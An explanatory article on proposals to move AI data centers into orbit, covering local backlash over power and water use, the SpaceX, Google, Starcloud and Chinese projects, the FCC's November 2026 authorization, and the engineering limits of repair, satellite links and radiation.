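# Moving AI Computing into Space to Reduce Competition with People for Earth's Resources

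## What data centers take from people, and what moving them could change

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the chips AI models run on and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, and they compete with households, farms and other industries for power, land and water. Several companies, including SpaceX and Google, want to put some of this computing in orbital data centers, which are satellites or groups of satellites that run AI chips on their own solar power. A more speculative idea is that advanced AI systems would later build most of their industry in space, where sunlight and raw material are plentiful, and leave Earth to people.

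The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, thousands of chips share one calculation for weeks or months and constantly exchange partial results, so they need very fast links to one another. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and a much smaller group of chips can handle each request alone. Satellites exchange data more slowly than neighboring racks in a building do, so the research group Forethought expects orbital data centers to handle only inference, at least early on (*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, 2026).

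### What a data center uses

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so data centers need power to run the chips and more power, often with water, to cool them. Their power demand is unusually concentrated compared with other industries. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 update from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and use. Data centers also need land for server halls and substations, and at some sites for gas turbines or solar arrays.

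The IEA puts the electricity use of all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, at about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, that is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW). Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity that year, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). Their installed capacity, the most they could draw at once, is roughly 120 GW, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Capacity is much higher than the average draw partly because operators fill new halls with servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first.

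The IEA has slightly raised its projection for data centers' electricity use in 2030. In April 2025, its announcement *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* put the figure at about 945 TWh, a little more than Japan's total electricity consumption. A year later the projection was 950 TWh. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November 2026, projects 1,000 TWh, an average draw of about 114 GW, with AI-optimized sites accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

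Two opposing trends make any such projection fragile. The energy needed per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers consume now. But generating video, or having an AI system work through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer, and these uses are spreading. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025 despite the efficiency gains.

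Data centers' 1.7% share puts little strain on the world's power supply as a whole, but they can strain local grids. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data center capacity than the grids can now support, Asianet Newsable reports from the *Outlook*, though the IEA adds that developers will not build all of it. TechRadar reports that the agency finds no consistent link between data center growth and higher electricity prices, and that a large, steady customer can even lower other people's bills where a region has spare capacity and the operator covers its own costs. But households can end up paying for new lines and power plants if the utility has to build them and spreads the cost over everyone.

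Before it opens, a data center also needs processors, memory chips, transformers, batteries, minerals for its power electronics, and the building itself. Several of these are scarce. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines jumped 70% in 2025.

Moving a data center into orbit would affect these two groups of inputs very differently. A satellite uses no grid power, cooling water or land for the data center itself, although it still needs launch sites and ground stations. It also needs the same chips. In Forethought's cost model, the computing hardware for one gigawatt costs $25.6 billion wherever it runs, out of a five-year total of $37.6 billion for a site on the grid. About two thirds of the grid site's cost is therefore for hardware that an orbital data center would also need, along with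 rockets, solar panels and radiators.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

Competition for power and water had become an election issue in the United States by late 2026. On 3 November, towns, cities and counties in ten states voted on 41 ballot measures about data centers, though no state held a statewide vote on the question. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), a count for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, reports that voters chose the side that limited development in 40 of them. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), in *Newsweek*, gives the same totals. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

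Nor did most of these places ban data centers. Bonatesta sorts the 40 results as follows.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 |
| Approved a requirement that voters consent to certain projects | 2 |
| Approved a financial guarantee from developers who seek tax incentives | 1 |
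| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated a measure that favored data centers | 13 |

The measures set their thresholds by the land, power and water a data center uses. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), whose headline is wrong about both the states and the bans, describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The most common approach, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site draws forty times that much power.

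Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Voters there told a reporter that they were most afraid of rising electricity bills, but also worried about noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects, as WVXU reported in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In Sunbury, 79% voted for a ban on large facilities, and in Perry, 87% voted for restrictions. In support of data centers, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce cites a study by its research foundation, which counted $40 billion of past and planned data center investment in the state through 2030, as well as jobs and tax revenue.

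These measures reached the ballot mostly in places where a project had already caused a fight, so the result of 40 out of 41 does not measure national opinion. Broader evidence points the same way, but less strongly. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll ranked data centers below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites both polls, along with a Reuters report that Democrats who campaigned partly on a construction moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

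The votes may have little practical effect on computing for some years. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, WVXU reports, and analysts told Reuters that developers might simply move to other states. The votes restrict where companies can build but don't reduce demand for computing. Two weeks after the election, Rick Ward, the founder of OrbitsEdge, a start-up that designs and sells small computers for satellites, argued for putting data centers in orbit because one on the ground may be worth a lot to the country but rather little to the town that hosts it (Saxena, *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, 2026). He also said that computing in orbit costs far more today than on the ground.

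### Low Earth orbit and the dawn-dusk orbit

Most proposed orbital data centers would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. It is the cheapest part of space to reach, and it is close enough for quick responses. Saxena notes that a signal takes 25 to 60 milliseconds to reach a satellite in low orbit and return, compared with 600 or more for a geostationary satellite, which stays above one spot on the equator at a height of about 36,000 km.

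A satellite in low orbit circles Earth in about an hour and a half, and in most such orbits it spends about a third of that time in Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of that darkness. It passes close to both poles, and its plane is roughly at right angles to the Sun's rays, so the satellite travels above the line between day and night and its panels stay in sunlight. Because Earth moves around the Sun, the orbit's plane must turn about one degree a day, or it would lose this alignment within weeks. Earth's slight bulge at the equator turns the plane without any fuel if the orbit has the right combination of height and tilt. Engineers call such orbits sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is the one that gets the most sunlight. Scientific American, in *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*, reports that most proposals for orbital data centers rely on it.

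Forethought estimates that a solar panel in space produces roughly three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Textbook values for sunlight give a similar ratio, between four and five. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1.36 kilowatts, or about 33 kilowatt-hours over 24 hours. A square meter in a sunny desert receives about seven or eight kilowatt-hours a day, averaged over the year. The gap is smaller if the panel on the ground turns to follow the Sun, and larger if the site is cloudier. The advantage comes mainly from the hours that a panel on the ground loses to night, low sun and weather. Stronger light adds little, since clear noon sunlight on the ground already reaches about 1 kilowatt per square meter.

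Those lost hours also add the cost of backup power. A data center runs day and night, so one that depends on solar power on the ground needs batteries or gas turbines at night, while a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs very little storage. But the factor of three to five is a ratio of energy per panel. Whether energy from orbit is cheaper depends on the launch price, the cost of putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit.

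### Three claims about moving computing into space

People who discuss computing in space often treat three separate claims as one. The cost claim is that computing in orbit can become cheaper than computing on the ground for the company that pays for it. The relief claim is that moving data centers to space would leave people more of Earth's electricity, land and water without doing comparable damage elsewhere. The departure claim is that sufficiently advanced AI systems would choose to go to space and leave people alone.

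Even if computing in orbit becomes cheaper than computing on the ground, it will relieve Earth only to the extent that it replaces construction there. Suppose that the launch price falls to $100 per kilogram, from about $1,500 today, and that an orbital gigawatt then costs $35.0 billion over five years, as in Forethought's middle scenario, compared with $37.6 billion for a site on the grid. Companies put 20 GW of computing into orbit and save money on every gigawatt. If demand for AI is large enough, they also build every site they had planned on the ground, and a family in Ohio still lives beside the same substation and pays the same bill. The price of orbital computing can also leave out environmental harm that operators don't pay for. Researchers at Saarland University calculated that an orbital data center could cause about ten times the emissions of one on Earth, once they counted rocket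 launches and the hardware that burns up on reentry, as Scientific American reports. Starcloud, a company that plans such satellites, estimates a tenfold saving in emissions compared with a site that runs on natural gas.

People could also get relief without any AI system choosing to leave Earth. If governments closed their grids to new data centers and companies sent all their new computing into dawn-dusk orbits, towns would keep their water and the pressure on the grid would ease. But people would have brought this about through laws and budgets, and operators would still command the satellites from the ground, so it would not show where an AI system would build if it could choose. Such a system might keep its chips in orbit and its mines and factories on Earth, where the ore, water and working industry already are. Data centers used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. If they all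 left, machines could still compete with people for the other 98.3%, as well as for farmland and mines.

Competition for resources on Earth could also ease without orbit becoming a cheaper or more profitable place to compute. A ban on new data centers could relieve a region even if computing in orbit still cost more, though companies or their customers would pay the difference. An AI system not bound by any company's finances might leave Earth even if orbital data centers had never earned a profit.

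## The case for data centers in orbit

Companies that want to build data centers in orbit point first to delays on the ground, where the lack of a grid connection, a water supply or a local permit can hold up a project. Philip Johnston, chief executive of the start-up Starcloud, calls energy infrastructure the main obstacle to the industry's growth, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

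A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit avoids all of this. It generates its own nearly constant power. Radiators, panels that emit heat as infrared light, replace the cooling water. County boards have no authority over it. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* compares the plan to moving a factory out of town to escape the zoning rules.

The builders expect this advantage to grow as they build more. On the ground, developers take the best sites first, and later projects compete with earlier ones for power lines, turbines and water. Each new town can also refuse a data center, as voters did in most of the ballot measures of November 2026. In orbit, a company can design one satellite and make thousands of copies. The thousandth gets as much sunlight as the first, and one license can cover them all. Mass production usually lowers the cost of each copy,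 and a reusable rocket costs less per flight the more often it flies. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. UA.News reports that he expects computing to grow much faster in orbit because it doesn't require expanding the power system on the ground first.

This reasoning is more convincing for power and permits than for chips, which are just as scarce for a satellite as for a site on the ground. Builders also need rockets and solar panels in quantities that no company yet makes. Whether the limits in orbit ease with scale depends on how quickly factories expand and how far launch prices fall.

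### Moving industry off Earth, from O'Neill to Bezos

The idea of sparing Earth by moving industry into space is much older than AI data centers. In "The Colonization of Space" (*Physics Today*, September 1974), the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that if work began soon, people could move nearly all industry away from Earth's biosphere in less than a century. Colonists would live in large rotating cylinders powered by sunlight and built mostly from lunar material. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes only about a twentieth as much energy as lifting it off Earth, and O'Neill proposed to do it with an electromagnetic launcher, later known as a mass driver. In a 1975 article in *Science*, "Space Colonies and Energy Supply to the Earth", he proposed that the colonies build solar power stations in orbit and sell the energy to Earth, beaming it down as microwaves.

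Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of the rocket company Blue Origin, was a student at Princeton while O'Neill taught there. In a May 2019 presentation, "Going to Space to Benefit Earth", Bezos based his argument on compound growth in energy use. At 3% a year, energy use doubles about every 24 years and grows roughly 370-fold in two centuries. At that rate, he said, people would need to cover Earth's whole surface with solar panels within a few hundred years. To avoid rationing, he proposed moving heavy industry into space and keeping Earth for homes and light industry. He had already applied the idea to computing at a conference in 2016 by proposing giant chip factories in space that would send only the finished chips down to Earth.

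Computing suits this plan better than most industries. A steel mill in orbit would need deliveries of ore and some way to return the steel, whereas a data center's product is information, which a laser or radio link can carry. O'Neill wanted to send energy to Earth, but an orbital data center would use the energy it collects in orbit and send down only the results.

But today's projects would launch every panel, chip and radiator from Earth, leaving out the part of O'Neill's plan that was meant to make it affordable. Musk has spoken of factories and a mass driver on the Moon, but only as a later stage, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026). Bezos expects slow progress. At a technology conference in Turin in October 2025, he predicted that data centers in space would cost less than those on the ground within a couple of decades.

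### Musk's 100 gigawatts a year

Musk's case is more about growth than about sparing Earth. In February 2026, SpaceX merged with his AI company, xAI, which gave its future satellites a customer. In the announcement, he calculated that launching one million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing every year. That is almost twice the average power draw of all the world's data centers in 2025.

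Live Trading News reports that SpaceX gives the same target in the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale. SpaceX compares 100 GW to about a fifth of total US power production and says 10 GW a year would already be commercially attractive.

The case depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a complete satellite, with its panels, chips and radiators, can weigh as little as 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The second is that rockets can launch often enough to lift a million tons a year. Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, should eventually lift about 100 tons per flight, so this would take 10,000 flights a year, or one every 53 minutes.

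The total also wouldn't keep growing at that pace forever. Johnston expects the first generations of these satellites to work for about five years without repair. If SpaceX's last equally long, a fleet that adds 100 GW a year would level off at 500 GW, after which new satellites would only replace worn-out ones. That is still roughly as much power as the United States generates on average.

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, but he has since given estimates of up to five, according to Live Trading News. In the prospectus, SpaceX tells investors that the business relies on technologies that are unproven or don't yet exist, and that it may never be commercially viable. It adds that a breakthrough in nuclear or other power on the ground could weaken the case for orbit. Companies list such risks partly for legal protection,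 so the warnings aren't a forecast, but they do show how much of the plan is still untested.

Starship is unfinished. Its third version first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, when it released 26 communications satellites. After the next flight, in November, SpaceX caught the upper stage with its launch tower for the first time but lost the booster. SpaceX has yet to launch Starship with a full 100-ton load or fly the same vehicle again quickly.

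### Five projects and what has flown

Starcloud was the first company to put a leading data center chip in orbit. In November 2025 it launched Starcloud-1, a satellite of about 60 kilograms carrying a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI on the ground. The company used it to run one of Google's small language models and to train an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that a standard AI chip can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit. But an H100 draws less than a kilowatt, and Starcloud has described an eventual data center of 5 GW, more than five million times as much. Its solar and cooling panels would measure about four kilometers on each side. In early 2026 the company asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to fly up to 88,000 satellites.

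Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, is an attempt to make a cluster of satellites act like one data center. In the main example, 81 satellites fly in a dawn-dusk orbit about 650 km up, all within a kilometer of the cluster's center. They stay close because a laser beam spreads with distance, so a nearby receiver catches more light and can receive data faster. On the ground, Google demonstrated a link that carried 800 gigabits per second each way. It also tested its own AI chip, the TPU, in a proton beam to imitate radiation in space. The chip's memory, its most sensitive part, began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose that Google expects a shielded satellite to receive in five years.

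Google launched an experimental Suncatcher satellite on a SpaceX rocket in October 2026, UA.News reports, and later said it had received the first AI response generated on a TPU in orbit. One satellite can show that the chip works, but it can't test the tight formation or the links between satellites that the design depends on.

China's project has launched the most computing satellites of the five, but for a different purpose. On 14 May 2025, a Long March rocket carried up the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space. Lasers link the satellites at up to 100 gigabits per second. Together, the satellites can perform about five quadrillion operations per second, roughly as many as two or three H100 chips. They analyze images and sensor readings in orbit instead of waiting for a ground station and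 sending down all the raw data. The developers plan about 2,800 satellites, but much of the work would still be on data collected in space. This would free up fewer resources on Earth than moving chatbots or video generation into orbit.

Blue Origin has not launched anything for its Project Sunrise. It asked the FCC in March 2026 to approve up to 51,600 satellites and was still waiting for an answer in late November, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). UA.News points out that the project would also give Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket a steady supply of cargo.

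SpaceX calls its constellation Starmind. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 meters across when unfolded, New Atlas reports, with a rack of computing modules in the middle, a large solar array and a smaller set of radiators with liquid running through them. Each satellite's chips would draw 175 kilowatts on average and up to 250 at peak. One million satellites would draw an average of 175 gigawatts, about three times the average draw of all data centers in 2025. Lasers would connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet network, which would send the results to the ground.

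On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbit that it designed with SpaceX. According to Live Trading News, it combines 72 of Nvidia's Rubin AI processors with 36 general-purpose processors in a third of the space of the equivalent rack on the ground. Nvidia says the computer can tolerate radiation and recover when a charged particle flips a bit. Nvidia didn't give its mass, power draw, price or launch date, so Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton can't yet be checked against this computer.

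No Starmind satellite has flown either, and SpaceX has given more than one date for the first launch. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors in October that launches would begin in 2027, and UA.News reports that Musk expects them from the third quarter of that year. In its prospectus, SpaceX says deployment could start as early as 2028, and CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports the same date. The dates would agree if SpaceX launched test satellites in 2027 and working ones a year later, though the company may have moved its schedule forward.

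| Project | Flown | US license for a constellation | Requested or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One satellite with one H100, November 2025 | None | 88,000 satellites; a 5 GW data center |
| Suncatcher (Google) | One experimental satellite, October 2026 | None | Clusters of about 81 satellites |
| Three-Body (Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space) | 12 satellites, May 2025 | Not applicable | About 2,800 satellites |
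| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Nothing | Application pending | 51,600 satellites |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Nothing | Up to one million satellites, with conditions | 100 GW of new computing a year |

### The FCC authorization of 25 November 2026

The FCC licenses American satellites because they use radio. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to operate up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, and the agency received more than 1,500 public comments. It approved the application in part on 25 November (order DA 26-1273), the first time the United States had authorized a constellation of orbital data centers.

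The order is narrower than the headlines suggested. It covers orbits between 500 and 1,002 km, and the upper limit is about half the height SpaceX had asked for. TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'* explains that the radio permission is for backup links and for tracking and commanding the satellites, which would normally communicate by laser.

Some of the satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted only 30 degrees from the equator. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would pass through Earth's shadow on nearly every circuit, so they wouldn't get the promised near-constant sunlight. They would need larger batteries, or would have to slow or stop their work in the dark.

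*FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, half a million by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. If it misses a deadline, it could lose the authorization. The timetable is generous by the FCC's standards, since the agency normally gives operators six years to deploy half their satellites and nine to deploy them all. It would still be very hard to meet, because going from half a million to a million in the last two years would mean adding about 685 satellites a day. Starlink has a little over 11,000 in orbit after seven years of launches.

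Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's request. Amazon doubted that SpaceX could ever deploy so many satellites and suggested that it might take centuries, according to Mathur in *Data centres in space?*. The FCC replied that judging commercial viability wasn't its job, and that it doesn't limit how many satellites may share similar orbits. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, proposed approval in phases, each tied to a demonstration, but the FCC rejected that too.

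The FCC addressed some of the opponents' safety concerns, which included collisions, satellites that fail before SpaceX can dispose of them, and debris that hits people on the ground. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), SpaceX promised to check each satellite at a lower altitude before raising it to its working orbit. It must also tell the FCC every six months how often its satellites came close to other objects and how often they had to change course, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). The FCC did less to address the concerns of astronomers, who had warned that the satellites' heat would interfere with infrared observations. SpaceX pledged to work with the National Science Foundation on optical observations, but not on infrared ones.

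The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for orbits below 600 km but put off its decision on higher ones, and the company must file a new application with a final plan before it deploys anything there, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The usual rule is to let old satellites burn up in the atmosphere, but SpaceX had asked to move those in the higher orbits into disposal orbits around Earth or the Sun. The FCC found that SpaceX hadn't supplied enough information, according to Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*, whose headline mistakenly includes OneWeb, another satellite operator. For now, SpaceX can use only the lowest 100 km of a band about 500 km deep. The limit also affects solar power, because even a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km passes through Earth's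 shadow for part of the year, and a higher one does so less.

In July, Earthjustice's *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) had called for the FCC to conduct a single environmental review of all such projects before licensing any of them. The agency says it will decide the remaining applications under its regular procedures.

### What the companies promise people on the ground

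Blue Origin makes the most direct promise of relief, telling the FCC that Project Sunrise would ease pressure on American communities by moving energy- and water-intensive computing off the ground. This applies Bezos's 2019 argument to one industry. When Google announced Suncatcher, it said the approach would minimize the impact on Earth's resources, but it presented the project mainly as a way to expand AI computing. Starcloud claims both lower emissions and lower costs. Johnston puts infrastructure in orbit at less than $5 million per megawatt, against $12 million to $15 million in the United States. Those figures must leave out the chips, which cost about $25.6 million per megawatt in Forethought's model, so even that saving would cut the total cost by much less than half.

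The Three-Body developers promise faster analysis of data from space. Nvidia's announcement is also about what the machine can do, and in it Musk says that space will become the most economical place to compute.

SpaceX promises both less harm to communities and the environment and more computing, depending on the audience. In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that orbital computing could exceed construction on the ground in scale and speed, with much less environmental impact. Musk wrote in the merger announcement that meeting AI's demand for electricity on the ground would cause hardship for communities and the environment. But when SpaceX asked the FCC to waive a step that would have slowed its application, it argued that a waiver would bring AI computing to consumers, businesses and government sooner. SpaceX also described the constellation, in a passage quoted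 in a public notice from the FCC (2026), as a first step toward a civilization that can use the Sun's full power, which would require far more computing regardless of where the first part is located.

None of these promises commits a company to build less on Earth. SpaceX also plans two supercomputing centers in Texas and Arizona at a cost of more than $74 billion, Qazinform reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the full cost of an AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that price, SpaceX's two centers would add more than a gigawatt of computing.

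## The case for keeping computing on the ground

Skeptics of orbital data centers accept that sunlight is plentiful in space, but they point out that a data center also needs repairs, upgrades and very fast links between its chips, all of which are easier to provide on the ground. Most of their objections would remain even if launches were cheap and heat were easy to shed.

At an event hosted by *The Indian Express* in February 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called data centers in space "ridiculous" under present conditions. According to TechRadar, he compared the cost of launches with the cost of power on Earth and asked "how you are going to fix a broken GPU in space". GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, still break a lot, he said. He thinks orbital data centers will make sense someday but won't matter at scale this decade, as reported in Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's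 space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. He also conceded at the event that AI's total energy use is a legitimate concern, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman defends AI’s resource consumption and ridicules Musk’s plan* (2026).

Altman competes with Musk and so is not neutral, but the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that he had himself considered buying Stoke Space, a rocket company, to put data centers in orbit (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also cites Deutsche Bank's view that the obstacles are more a matter of engineering than of physics. Many doubters could agree with that but still question how much the engineering will cost and how long it will take.

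### Repair and obsolescence

Chips often fail on the ground, and operators are used to it. Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100 processors that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. The computers save their progress at intervals, so once a technician swaps the faulty part, the training run can resume from the last saved point.

Technicians can't reach a satellite to repair it. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center would lose about 9% of its computing capacity a year. At that rate, it would lose about 38% in five years (1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38).

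The true failure rate could be higher or lower. At Meta's pace, a full year of failures would equal about 17% of the processors, so the 9% figure must count only some of those failures. A restart fixes some of the faults that stop a training run, so not every failure means a dead chip. Satellites avoid dust and humidity but are exposed to radiation, and outside a dawn-dusk orbit they heat and cool every time they pass through Earth's shadow. Nobody has yet flown enough AI chips for long enough to measure how these conditions affect the failure rate.

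Operators must buy a replacement for a dead chip whether it is on the ground or in orbit, but the failure costs more in orbit. On the ground, the new chip goes into the old slot and uses the existing power supply and cooling. In orbit, the dead chip's share of the solar panels and radiators becomes useless, so the replacement needs a new set and another launch. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything in orbit except the chips, which comes to roughly $2.6 billion per gigawatt in its middle scenario.

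That surcharge applies to an operator that must keep its full capacity for all five years. An operator that let capacity decline would still average about 80% of it, so its panels and radiators would cost about 25% more per unit of work, not 38%. It might also save on solar cells. The model assumes cheap silicon cells that lose 8% of their output a year, and it adds about 50% more cells to make up for the loss. But if the chips fail at nearly the same rate, a satellite needs less power as it ages and could carry a smaller array. Forethought mentions this saving but leaves it out of its figures.

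The builders propose treating satellites as disposable, as SpaceX already does with Starlink. The company's plan could involve up to 100 million processors, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 25,000 of them would fail every day. Inference tolerates failures much better than training does. One broken chip can halt a training run across thousands of others, but a satellite that answers requests on its own can fail without affecting the rest of the fleet.

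Chips also go out of date quickly. Every few years, new chips do five to ten times as much work per watt. An operator would therefore want to replace its chips after about five years even if none had failed. This helps the builders, because a satellite doesn't need to last for fifteen. But on the ground, the operator can put the new chips in the same hall and get several times as much computing from the same power supply. A satellite's power can only ever run the chips that were on board at launch, even though the builders say that power is the scarcest input. In Forethought's model, ground sites spread the cost of buildings and power equipment over 20 years, while everything in orbit is worthless after five.

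### Links between satellites

To train a large model, an operator gives each rack of chips a complete copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each rack calculates how its batch would change the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that store what the model has learned. The racks must average their changes before the next step to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, this requires moving terabytes of data at every step. Communication can take 20% to 50% of the training time even in a data center with very fast cables.

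Inference involves no such averaging, and a model with a trillion parameters needs a few racks at most. Memory speed limits the performance of these racks more than the network does. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026), a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, thinks a single satellite should soon be able to run such a model by itself.

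Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, roughly a gigawatt of computing in each case. In his comparison, each rack has 72 links of 800 gigabits per second, while each satellite has four to six links of 100 gigabits per second. He arranged the satellites in either a flat grid or a cube and calculated the bisection bandwidth, which is how much data one half of the machines can send to the other half each second.

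| | Racks on the ground | Satellites in a flat grid | Satellites in a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 28,800 | 2.25 | 10 |
| Delay across the network (microseconds) | 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

Bandwidth limits training speed. For each token, a word or piece of a word, training takes about six operations per parameter. Each step also moves about 12 bytes per parameter between the two halves of the network. With a million tokens per step, training takes 6 × 1,000,000 ÷ 12, or 500,000, operations for every byte moved between the halves. The cube can move 10 terabytes per second, so it can perform at most 5 quintillion operations per second. The racks on the ground perform about 2,000 quintillion, which is 400 times as fast. The flat grid is even slower than the cube. Van Berkel calls his model crude and treats a hundredfold or greater rise in training costs as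 only a rough indication.

In its Suncatcher design, Google tries to close this gap by placing satellites only a few hundred meters apart. Google suggests that at this distance one pair of transceivers could carry one to two terabits per second, and several beams together could bring a link to 10 terabits per second. Links that fast would raise the cube's maximum speed a hundredfold, to about a quarter of the speed on the ground. At the 800 gigabits per second that Google has demonstrated, the cube would be about 50 times slower than the racks.

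Even the faster figure is optimistic, because the usual methods of averaging send the data across the middle of such a network more than once. The formation would also be hard to fly. Google's main example has 81 satellites, while a formation of 8,000 would need 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams, all constantly aimed at moving neighbors. In a cube, the satellites would have to avoid shading one another. Data would have to go around any satellite that failed, and debris from a collision could hit the next satellite a few hundred meters away.

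Starcloud wants to avoid the links by attaching computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine, so that cables could connect the chips as they do on the ground. This would solve the bandwidth problem, but nobody has yet tried to assemble a data center in orbit.

Software might also reduce the traffic. If each step used ten million tokens instead of one million, the racks would exchange a tenth as much data for the same amount of work, though a model learns less efficiently if the batches become too large. Groups of chips could also train separately for many steps before combining their results, which researchers have tried on the ground with small models. But Van Berkel sees no obvious substitute for the averaging step. He considers competitive training of the largest models in orbit within two or three years "not credible", and thinks even ten years is optimistic. His ten-year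 judgment is less secure, because links of 10 terabits per second would remove most of the gap in his own model.

### Radiation

Over the years, radiation builds up electric charge inside a chip's transistors until they leak current or stop working. A single particle can also flip a bit in memory, which corrupts data without harming the chip. Radiation-hardened chips exist, but they are expensive and several generations behind, so the builders want to fly ordinary AI chips shielded by a layer of metal.

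Google tested a version of the TPU called Trillium in a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons. A chip in Suncatcher's orbit, shielded by 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad over five years. Trillium's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, and Google found no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad, 20 times the five-year dose. NASA has exposed Nvidia processors to 6,000 rad without permanent failures.

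These margins shrink quickly with altitude. Forethought estimates that chips behind the same shielding would receive about 50 rad a year at 400 km but 1,000 to 2,000 rad at 800 km. At the higher altitude, Google's memory chips would take one or two years to reach the dose at which they malfunctioned. SpaceX's current limit of 600 km is therefore low enough for the chips, but the company also hopes to use higher orbits. Thicker shielding would help there, and at a launch price of $500 per kilogram, a 20-millimeter shell would cost around $200,000 to launch, compared with $9 million for the chips inside it.

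A processor like the H100 would suffer hundreds of bit flips a day in low orbit, but standard error-correcting codes would repair nearly all of them. Forethought estimates that between 0.01 and 0.1 errors per processor per year would go uncorrected. In a cluster the size of Meta's, that is between one every two days and four or five a day. Meta's engineers already dealt with about eight hardware failures a day, so even a training run could probably tolerate these errors.

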